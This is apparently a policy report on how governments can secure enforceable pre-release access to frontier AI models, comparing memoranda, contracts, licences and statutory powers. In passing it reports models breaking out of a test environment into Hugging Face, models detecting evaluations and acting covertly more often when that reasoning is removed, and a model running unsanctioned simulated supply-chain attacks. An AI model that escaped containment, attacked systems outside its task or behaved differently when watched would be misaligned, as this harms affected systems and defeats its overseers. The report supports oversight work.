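# Legal Instruments That Give Governments Enforceable Access to Frontier AI Models Before Release

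## Government evaluators and the four legal instruments

Governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have set up teams to test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, often before release. In the US and the UK this testing is voluntary, and companies can withdraw from it. Governments can record or secure their access in four ways: memoranda of understanding, procurement contracts, licence conditions and statutory powers. These differ mainly in whom they bind and what happens to a company that refuses.

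### Frontier models and the case for testing them early

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer chemistry questions, summarise a contract and carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. A model gains these abilities through training on very large amounts of data. Its developer (the company that trains it) does not program them one by one, and learns what a new model can do largely by testing it.

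The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British testing body, lists abilities that are dangerous in the wrong hands: help with cyber crime, with biological and chemical science, and with getting weapons. It also lists signs that a model might deceive its operators or replicate on its own. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed a real case of the cyber risk: two of its models had gone beyond their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

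The British founding paper explains why the government did not want to rely on developers' own tests. In 2023 most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that had built them, to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. National security testing is harder still, because some tests need secret knowledge that only a state has. To judge whether a model gives real help to someone making a nerve agent, the tester has to know which steps defeat most people who try and which of the model's answers are right. A developer can hire good chemists, but they would not have access to the classified files. The US government has taken the same view of hacking. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber operations, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*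 (2026) notes that the director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models meet the threshold.

Evaluators want pre-deployment access, meaning the ability to test a model before anyone outside the developer gets it. They want it because the developer can still respond to a bad result by strengthening the safeguards, delaying the launch or holding the model back. The developer has fewer options after release, and almost none for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its files and nobody can recall the copies. The access window is the number of days evaluators have with the model before a stated release event. Under the American order, for example, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days before the model goes to selected "trusted partners".

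A test of this kind does not certify that a model is safe. In 2023 the UK government described its institute's tests as an early warning system and wrote that the institute would not designate any AI system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. A government can therefore easily have access to a model without the authority to stop its release, or the reverse.

### The evaluators

A government evaluator is a public body that tests models itself rather than reading the developer's account of its own tests. The oldest is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It grew out of a government taskforce that started work in April 2023, and took its present form that November, around the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) records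 that the new name came with a wider mandate, which includes AI-enabled cyber attacks. AISI's founding paper states that it "is not a regulator".

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and with drawing technical talent into government at lower salaries than industry pays. The paper also points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on companies' goodwill.

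Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

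Control of CAISI is less settled. News reports since October 2026 call the Commerce Department's testing body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently CAISI under a new name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story from The Information, described a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, described a request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office, and the resulting worries about independence. Anyone who drafts a right of access has to name the body that holds it, and the American body has apparently had three names in under two years, which is a reason to add "or any successor".

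The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI (GPAI) models under the EU AI Act. Its access to models rests on legislation, whereas AISI and CAISI rely on the consent of the companies. Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Just before enforcement began, the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

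### Four ways to bind a developer

An MoU records an intention, while the other three instruments impose obligations on different groups. A contract binds those who sign it, a licence condition binds anyone who wants the licence, and a statutory power binds anyone the law covers.

A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a written record of what two parties intend to do, and usually neither can enforce it in court. Whatever its title, a court can still treat the document as a contract if the parties meant to create legal obligations, so officials who want to avoid this normally include a sentence saying that it is not legally binding. They give up enforcement but can act faster, because an MoU needs no legislation and no purchasing budget.

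A procurement contract is a binding agreement under which a government buys goods or services. A department that buys a developer's current model can make early access to the next one a term of the contract, which a court can enforce. But this duty exists only if the developer agrees to it, so a developer that does not want government business can avoid it. The duty also covers only what the clause specifies and normally ends when the contract does.

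A licence condition is a duty attached to a permission that a company needs in order to act. Banks, drug manufacturers and mobile phone operators all work under such permissions. Legislation forbids the activity without a licence, and an authority then attaches conditions to the licences it grants. A government therefore cannot create a licence condition for frontier models by administrative decision alone. It needs a law that requires a licence for some step, such as offering the model to the public.

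A statutory power is an authority, given by legislation, to demand something from a company even if it has not agreed to anything or applied for anything. The power's reach depends on which models and companies the law covers, and at what stage of development. Reach is a serious difficulty for most countries. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, observes that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. A British power would need to apply to an activity within that jurisdiction, such as the supply of the model to British customers. It would also need a sanction for refusal, such as a fine, a court order or the loss of a licence, because without one the government could do little to enforce its demand.

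### One cancelled test, four outcomes

A hypothetical developer plans to launch a new model on 1 March. It has arranged for the government evaluator to run cyber and biology tests on the model during the last fourteen days before launch. On 15 February it writes to cancel the tests because a rival has brought its own launch forward and the engineers who were going to support the evaluators are busy. It keeps its launch date. Nobody has said that the model is dangerous, but people outside the company have no way to know whether it is.

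Suppose first that the arrangement rests on an MoU. The evaluator cannot go to court, because the developer has broken no legal duty. It can call the company, ask a minister to call the chief executive, or offer a shorter test. It can also disclose that the company has pulled out, if the confidentiality terms allow that and it is willing to damage the relationship it depends on for the next model. On 1 March it can start testing the public version like any other customer, with the safeguards switched on.

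Pressure on such an arrangement can also come from the developer's own government. In 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, then reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph story carried by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". Britain regained its access through diplomacy and had no legal claim to press against the developers.

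If the same promise is in a procurement contract, the evaluator must first find out on 15 February whose contract it is. If a health or defence ministry bought the model, that ministry holds the rights, and the evaluator has to persuade it to use them. Depending on the terms, the ministry can give notice of breach, withhold payment or end the contract. It can also sue, though courts usually award money for a broken contract and order a party to perform only where money would be an inadequate remedy. The ministry has a fair argument that money is inadequate here, since it is hard to put a price on a biology test that never took place, but it has two weeks to win that argument. If the contract is worth less to the developer than beating its rival to market, the developer may prefer to break it and pay damages.

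A licence puts the pressure of the deadline on the developer. Suppose the law forbids offering a frontier model to the public without a licence, and the licence requires a completed government test. The evaluator can answer the letter of 15 February by saying that the model cannot launch without the test. The developer then has fourteen days to restore the test or get the condition waived, or it will break the law by launching on 1 March. It will probably ask for the waiver, and a government that is keen to have the model may grant it. The developer may also launch in other countries first. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece by Smith (2026), cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction. The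 percentages alone do not prove the cause, but they do show that developers are willing to delay or withhold releases in particular countries.

Under a statutory power, the developer needs no permission to launch, so the evaluator must initiate access by serving a formal demand with a deadline. Refusal breaks the law and leads to a sanction, whether or not the developer had promised access. The weakness is delay, because the developer can dispute whether the law covers an unreleased model, ask for an extension or challenge the demand in court, and any of these could take two weeks. Unless the law also includes a power to halt a release, the launch goes ahead on 1 March while the dispute over access continues. For this reason, the Commons committee's list of ten gaps in British law has separate entries for the lack of a power to obtain models and the lack of a power to restrict or halt their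 deployment.

A government can hold more than one of these instruments at once. If the MoU in the example had a statutory backstop (a legal power that applies if a voluntary arrangement fails), the evaluator would make the same telephone call on 15 February, but the developer would have more reason to listen.

### The position in December 2026

Government testing of AI models still depends on developers' agreement in the US and UK, while the EU has legal power to evaluate models. The White House finalised a framework in August for testing models' hacking abilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as voluntary, and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found in September that its text was still not public. Six companies have since promised the White House that they will hire external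 auditors by 31 December, but this pledge is also voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). In the UK, the Commons committee reported on 18 November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. Ministers had tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill a month earlier, but its scope is debatable. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a measure on AI cyber incidents that will need secondary legislation, while Smith reads it as a broad power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *The EU can now inspect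 AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release, though how long before depends on the wording of the Act.

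## Deciding what access to ask for and how to tell if it is enforceable

A promise of "pre-release access" leaves most of the important choices open, including which models it covers, when access begins, how long evaluators have and what they can do with the model. It also leaves open how later versions are treated, what staff help and computing evaluators get, what must stay confidential, what can be published, and what happens if the results are bad. Where the agreement doesn't settle these questions, the developer does, usually in the last weeks before a launch, when it has most reason to choose the least demanding option. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has developers bringing in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". That aim is sensible,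 but it leaves the company being tested to choose those times and depths.

### Covered models and the starting event

A right of access can cover a list of named models, any model above a measurable threshold, or any model that an official designates. A list goes out of date with the next launch. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on designation. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified threshold and applies it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. In October 2026, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage among the things the public did not know. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to fall just below the threshold, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether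 a model went untested because it was harmless or because nobody asked to test it.

The opposite risk is that the developer decides whether its model gets tested. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which the EU published to help developers comply with its AI Act, asks signatories to bring in independent external evaluators, but exempts a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The signatory makes that comparison itself, partly with light-weight benchmarks. A developer could follow the procedure, conclude that its new model is a modest update and never bring in an evaluator. A government can avoid this by requiring developers to notify it of every new model above a simple threshold, and then deciding itself which ones to test.

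The event that sets the deadline for testing matters as much as coverage. A new model typically goes first to the developer's own staff, then to selected partners, then to the public. If testing is only required "before public release", the model can be used for months at the first two stages with no outside test. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's graded comparison of nine companies, reports that OpenAI's external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. If the worry is that a model could sabotage code or escape its test environment, the danger begins with internal use. The American order counts back from sharing with trusted partners, which is earlier than public release but still too late to address those risks. Testing before internal use seems feasible. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety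 Testing* (2025), xAI said that all its outside tests came before broad internal deployment, though it did not name the testers.

### Length of the window

Evaluators have often had a week or less to test a model before release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects figures that developers and evaluators have published, many of them in system cards (developers' reports on a model's tests). AISI had eight days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 the following February. CAISI had about a week with each model. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had seven days with GPT-4.5 and about three weeks with GPT-5. The list is only a sample because many developers disclose no duration, and miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results.

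If a clause requires access before release but sets no minimum period, a developer can comply by giving evaluators three days, which may be too short for a useful assessment. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, received early versions of Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before launch and declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that in one to three weeks evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can run existing tests but usually lack the time to design new ones, adapt their tools to the model or repeat a test that failed.

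The European code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. In the United States, BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) records that a rejected draft allowed up to 90 days, that some industry officials pushed for 14, and that the signed order allows up to 30. Because "up to 30 days" sets only a maximum, a developer that gives one day has complied. A usable right needs a minimum period ("at least"), a choice between calendar and working days, and a rule that time lost when the connection fails does not count.

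### Depth of access

With black-box access, evaluators can send the model questions and tasks and read its responses, but cannot see its internal calculations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of current third-party evaluations. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each word it might have written, and often lets evaluators fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. White-box access lets evaluators inspect all of the model's internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels that combine these types of model access with the information and time an evaluator gets.

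| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including versions without safety training; switch filters off; read its reasoning | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it, change how it picks words, see word probabilities | Also tool settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
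| AL3 | Also read internal activity and inspect the filters directly | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues think developers can provide AL2 access today, so it is a reasonable first request for a new frontier model. They know of no outside evaluator that has tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model.

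Small differences in the wording of an access requirement can decide whether the access is useful. A filter is a separate program that blocks dangerous questions or answers, whereas a "helpful-only" version is a model that was never trained to refuse. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index lists helpful-only versions, or base models without any safety fine-tuning, as the deepest access that OpenAI and Meta gave, while Google DeepMind's evaluators got the model with its filters off. A model with its filters off but its refusal training in place may still decline to answer. Evaluators then record a low score for a model that could have done the task, and someone who later finds a way around the refusals gets the full ability. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, but the arrangement is voluntary, so they don't have to.

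Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box methods were unreliable for finding hidden behaviour. The case is now stronger because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted the passages of reasoning where OpenAI's o3 speculated about being tested. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An evaluator who can only send questions cannot run that experiment. Reading the model's reasoning helps, but it is not enough. In Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, measurements of the model's internals showed awareness of testing in 6.5% of cases, while the written reasoning showed it in 0.8%. Apollo has a commercial interest in deeper access, but the Claude figures come from Anthropic. Apollo proposes a rule that is easy to put into a clause: outside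 evaluators get whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they do not need it.

Developers' main objection is security. Charnock and colleagues accept that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that white-box access could in extreme cases help someone reconstruct its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They answer that evaluators can work on the developer's premises or through a controlled connection, so the weights never leave its servers. A government therefore has little reason to demand its own copy, which it would have to protect from foreign intelligence services.

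### Versions, help and computing

Evaluators sometimes test a version that is never released, because developers often supply an early checkpoint, a copy saved before training and safety work are finished. For example, AISI received an "early snapshot" of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change substantially in the 20 business days before release, so a longer access window makes this problem worse. Evaluators can address this by starting with a checkpoint and finishing on the launch candidate, as OpenAI allowed with GPT-5. The clause can also require the developer to list every difference between the tested version and the released one. Later updates need a separate rule. The code's definition of "model" helps, because for risk assessment it covers the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use.

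*Code of Practice for GPAI* calls for giving evaluators enough computing for long and repeated runs, and engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that would artificially lower scores. Without a named engineer at the developer, a login that breaks on Friday can delay work by three days. Query limits also cause delays, though less visibly. Several companies told Future of Life Institute that evaluators get higher quotas than ordinary customers but still face caps. Evaluators may also get too little information. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is better than nothing, but METR could not check the assurance against those results.

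### Confidentiality, publication and bad results

Access terms should protect both the developer's designs and the evaluator's test questions. A developer that keeps the questions can train its next model on the answers, and a government's questions may also be state secrets. The European code forbids signatories from storing or analysing evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. OpenAI's 2025 offer was weaker, promising no retention "upon request, if technically feasible". The American agreements of May 2026 support testing in classified environments, which protects confidential material more thoroughly.

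The terms should also specify who is responsible for containing the model. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet during outside cyber tests with reduced safeguards. In AISI's case, the evaluators had deliberately enabled internet access to imitate a real attacker. A developer could use such an incident to justify cutting off evaluators' access to the model, so the terms should also specify what each side must do after an incident and how soon testing resumes.

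Publication has been more open in practice than the written terms require. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company regularly publishes outside assessments, and METR published its full report on GPT-5. Yet tests before that release took place under a non-disclosure agreement, evaluators needed approval to publish, and the company had final say over what its system card included. Those terms would matter if an evaluator found something embarrassing. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows a standard that could serve as a template. Developers see the report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable, and the report discloses how long SecureBio had access to the model. A government evaluator will sometimes have good reasons not to publish, but it should at least secure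 the right to tell ministers and other agencies what it found.

Nearly all existing arrangements are vaguest about what happens after a bad test result. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that both companies made concrete security improvements after tests by CAISI and AISI. But the companies chose to make them, and the agreements of May 2026 still use the phrase "voluntary product improvements". Reviewers for the 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The weakest clause a government can ask for requires a written response within a few days, which doesn't oblige the company to fix anything. A stronger clause also requires a fix and a retest, and the strongest delays release until the retest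 is done.

### A 30-day window, day by day

In the illustrative schedule below, day 1 is a Monday and the developer plans to launch the day after the window closes. Thirty calendar days then contain 22 working days, slightly more than the European benchmark.

| Work | 30-day window | 10-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Open accounts, confirm which version is on the server | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Connect test software, fix broken tools and unwanted refusals, run a pilot | Days 2–4 | Days 2–4 |
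| Run automated tests; experts probe the model by hand | Days 5–14 | Days 5–8 |
| Read transcripts, repeat doubtful tests | Days 15–18 | Day 9 |
| Give findings to the developer | Day 19 | Day 10 |
| Developer strengthens safeguards | Days 20–25 | None |
| Retest the changed model | Days 26–29 | None |
| Final report | Day 30 | None |

Set-up takes four days in either case, because the software has to work before anyone can trust a score. The shorter window therefore mostly cuts the time at the end for fixes and retests. If the evaluators find on day 10 that the model gives real help with a pathogen, the developer can only launch it as it is or announce a delay, because there is no time to try a fix and check that it worked. METR's work on GPT-5 gives a rough comparison. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and reported preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the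 model on 7 August. That left six days to respond, the same as in the 30-day schedule, but no time for a retest.

The shorter window also weakens the tests. Suppose the evaluators want ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, and each attempt takes 200 queries. That makes a million queries, which at a cap of 100,000 a day takes the ten days from day 5 to day 14. The 10-day window leaves four days for runs, enough for four attempts per task. If the model succeeds at a dangerous task one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, the chance of seeing at least one success is about 65% with ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and about 34% with four (1 − 0.9⁴). With a cap of 25,000 queries a day, the evaluators would get one attempt per task and a 10% chance, even though they would still have ten days of access.

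A longer window requires the developer to keep engineers available and may cause it to fall behind a rival. If the developer will not give more time, evaluators can ask for deeper access instead. Charnock and colleagues point out that word probabilities give more precise estimates from fewer queries. They do not think this makes time and depth interchangeable, since evaluators also need time to use deeper access.

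### Five questions about enforceability

Access terms can be well chosen but unenforceable because the document containing them is not legally binding. Answering five questions will show whether a right of access is enforceable, whichever of the four instruments contains it.

1. Is there a duty? "Must" and "shall" usually create one, while "intends to", "aims to" and "where practicable" usually do not. The number has to be part of the duty too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the European code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, and the code offers its 20 business days only as an example. The external evaluators it requires are also ones the developer appoints, so a government evaluator cannot rely on it for a place.
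2. Can someone demand performance? The text should name who holds the right, preferably the evaluator itself, and let that body set a date.
3. Is there a sanction? Bad publicity may hurt a company, but it is not a legal consequence of refusal, and it works only if the evaluator is free to speak.
4. Can the sanction bite before release? A fine two years later may deter the next refusal, but it comes too late to test this model. The evaluator needs an order it can obtain within days, or a rule that makes launching without the test unlawful.
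5. Can the developer end the duty alone? It may be able to give notice, let an agreement expire, or describe a new model as an update to an old one. It may also be able to avoid the duty by launching somewhere else.

If the answer to the first question is no, the other four hardly matter. Even if the answers to the first three are yes, evaluators may still not have access to the model on launch day.

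A weak clause might read: "The company intends to give the institute access to major new models for up to 30 days before public release, where practicable." This states an intention, not a duty. Even if a court enforced it, it would require almost nothing, because the company decides which models are major and what is practicable, and a single day of access would satisfy "up to 30 days." A stronger version might read: "The company must give the institute, or any successor, at least 30 days' access to each model the institute designates, ending with the launch candidate, and must not let anyone outside the company use the model until those days have passed." This version creates a duty, identifies a body that can demand performance, and puts the company in breach as soon as it releases a model early. It still needs a sanction and a way to apply it quickly.

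Better drafting cannot fully settle the fifth question, because the answer depends on the instrument. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models, the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. However well AISI's terms were drafted, the companies would still have been free to stop submitting models.

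## Memoranda of understanding and voluntary frameworks

American and British evaluators get access to unreleased models by agreement, usually through a memorandum of understanding (MoU). According to press reports, Anthropic launched two models in September 2026 without letting AISI test them first. By 1 December, AISI was publishing tests of OpenAI's newest model with the model's cyber safeguards turned off. Neither company had a legal duty to give AISI access in either month.

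### When a memorandum binds

Any agreement with the government can be a contract, whatever its title, if both sides intended to make one, each gave something in exchange, and the official who signed had actual authority to commit the government. The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for most contract claims against the federal government, set out this test in *Trauma Service Group v. United States* (1997), a dispute over a "memorandum of agreement" with a military hospital.

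Authority to sign is the easiest of these to overlook. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that the official is exceeding his powers. The director of a testing body may have the power to sign a statement of plans but not a contract. An evaluator that wants an enforceable promise should start by asking its own lawyers who is allowed to sign.

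A developer that opens its model and gets test results, expert advice and a promise of secrecy in return has probably received what lawyers call "consideration", since courts rarely ask whether a bargain was a good one. A harder problem arises when a company promises only to share "the models it considers appropriate", because it can share none and still keep its promise. American courts call such a promise illusory and do not treat it as consideration.

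Intent depends mostly on the wording, and a sentence declaring the document non-binding will usually settle the matter.

Federal laboratories can also sign a binding agreement called a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under 15 U.S.C. 3710a. The laboratory contributes staff, services, equipment or intellectual property, but no money, to a specified piece of research. Its partner contributes any of these, or money. The statute distinguishes CRADAs from procurement contracts, so they don't require competitive bidding. It also partly addresses developers' worries about secrecy, because the laboratory may not disclose trade secrets it gets from the partner and can withhold commercially sensitive results for up to five years.

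NIST has used cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) for AI with the companies that joined the AI safety consortium it launched in 2024. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could presumably write one in which the developer's contribution is ten working days of access to the launch candidate. But no company has to sign, and CRADAs commonly let either side leave after giving notice, often of thirty days. A developer that gave notice when it finished training a model could be free of the obligation by launch day.

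English courts similarly ask whether the parties intended to create legal relations. They judge this from what the parties wrote and did, not from what either privately thought. In *RTS Flexible Systems v Molkerei Alois Müller* (2010), the UK Supreme Court found a contract between two companies that had never signed the formal document they were negotiating. In business dealings, the courts presume that an agreement is binding, and the party that denies this must show that it is not.

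Parties usually rebut that presumption with a clause in the document. In *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), the House of Lords gave effect to a clause declaring that a distribution agreement for paper goods was not a legal agreement, but held that the individual orders the seller had accepted under it were binding contracts. Similarly, a general access MoU might bind nobody, while a signed schedule for one model, with dates and a named version, might be a contract. A clause under which the parties "will agree a suitable window for each model" has a separate weakness, because English courts do not enforce an agreement to agree.

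An MoU can also carry more weight than its name suggests. In October 2025 OpenAI signed one with California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets in the state and was reviewing the company's plan to restructure. The memorandum recorded commitments on governance and safety oversight, and in return the attorney general did not oppose the restructuring. That exchange looks much more like a bargain than a statement of shared hopes, though whether a court would enforce a particular promise depends on its wording. The attorney general could also use existing legal powers over charities. The memorandum did not give any government evaluator access to a model.

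A single document can contain both binding and non-binding clauses. For example, companies often sign outline terms for a deal in which only the confidentiality clause is binding. If an access MoU followed this pattern, the developer could hold the government to confidentiality, but the government could not enforce its access to the model. An official who is offered such a draft can reasonably ask that the confidentiality and access clauses be either both binding or both non-binding.

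### The agreements with CAISI

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed MoUs with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. NIST's announcement described joint research on risks and ways to reduce them, along with access to "major new models" before and after their release, but did not define "major". By November the US institute and AISI had published a joint pre-release test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they published one of OpenAI's o1 in December.

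The Trump administration kept these agreements but revised them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson who said in May 2026 that the two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". NIST attributes the changes to directives from the commerce secretary and to the administration's AI Action Plan, but does not list the changes. A developer and an administration can evidently revise an access agreement between themselves, and the public may not learn whether evaluators got more or fewer days of access.

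Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in the same month, bringing the number of developers with a known agreement to five. The new agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as "targeted research". Staff from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. NIST calls the documents "agreements" and does not specify whether they are MoUs, CRADAs or something else. Only the wording could show whether they are binding, and NIST's press releases on the 2024 and 2026 agreements summarise the terms without reproducing them.

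The total of more than 40 evaluations includes assessments after release as well as before, and NIST gives no breakdown. CAISI also evaluates models it can test without anyone's permission, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which anyone can download. We therefore can't tell from the total how often developers gave CAISI a model before release, or how often they declined.

### Britain's memoranda

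The UK has published more text, but with less in it about testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes AISI, signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 and one with OpenAI that July. Both deal mainly with economic growth and the use of AI in public services, with some general language on cooperation with AISI. The OpenAI memorandum is expressly voluntary and not legally binding. Neither specifies a number of days or what happens if the company changes its mind.

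AISI and each company privately agree on the practical terms of a test, such as which version of the model AISI gets and which filters the developer turns off. Published memoranda are therefore a poor guide to how much access AISI has. AISI's published test results show that it gets far more than the occasional briefings the memoranda suggest.

### Executive Order 14409 and its framework

The executive order of June 2026 created a standing scheme for one kind of risk, models' ability to hack. It gave officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. Under section 3(b) of the text in the Federal Register, developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access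 to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners.

The phrase "would be able to" gives the developer an option. The process starts when a company asks whether its model is covered, and the order provides no penalty for not asking. The firmest language in the passage protects the developer by subjecting the government's access to confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property requirements.

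Two other provisions make it even harder to interpret the order as giving the government a right of access. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. Congress could still create such a requirement, but officials can't treat the framework as one. Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, provides that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government or "any other person". Even without these provisions, an executive order is an instruction to agencies and cannot oblige a private company to hand over a model unless a statute gives the president that power.

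When officials completed the framework in August, Stanciuc reported that talks on next steps were under way. The order is public, but the framework was still unpublished in September, and the benchmark is secret by design. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may therefore not know in advance whether their model meets the threshold. Companies that want to comply have to ask whether theirs does.

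CAISI does not appear in the order. The commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, appears only as one of the officials the designers had to consult. The United States therefore has at least two voluntary channels, CAISI's agreements and the NSA-led framework, and using one does not commit a developer to the other.

Ropes & Gray expects participation to become less voluntary in practice. It argues that once most large developers take part, a company that stays out faces informal pressure and damage to its reputation. Participation can also become a standard of care, the level of caution that a court expects of a reasonable company when somebody sues over harm. The argument has some merit, particularly for a company that is more worried about lawsuits than about the NSA. But a standard of care mainly helps people who have already been harmed, and it gives the evaluator no right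 to access the next model.

The same firm also lists reasons a developer might hesitate. A month of government access before partners see the model carries commercial and intellectual-property risks, and in June the protections were still negotiable. A developer based outside the United States may also find that its own government objects to sharing a model with an American signals intelligence agency.

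A later president can withdraw the order, as Trump withdrew Biden's main AI order in January 2025. But the American testing institute, which Axios traces to a Biden-era order of 2023, has continued to test models, under new names and revised agreements.

### The case for voluntary access

Officials who run these arrangements mostly defend them on practical grounds. An agency can sign an MoU as soon as a developer is willing, and the American institute went from signature to a published test in under three months. NIST also says it deliberately made the 2026 agreements flexible so that testing can keep up as AI changes. A statute that fixed the list of tests in 2024 would have left out some of the behaviour that evaluators looked for in 2026.

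Depth of access is a better argument, and AISI's own work supports it. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would attack out-of-bounds systems when its only instruction was to complete a cyber evaluation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the method. Language models simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk, and AISI ran the model with its cyber classifiers (filters that block attack activity) turned off. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. With the classifiers on, AISI could not have told what the model attempts without them.

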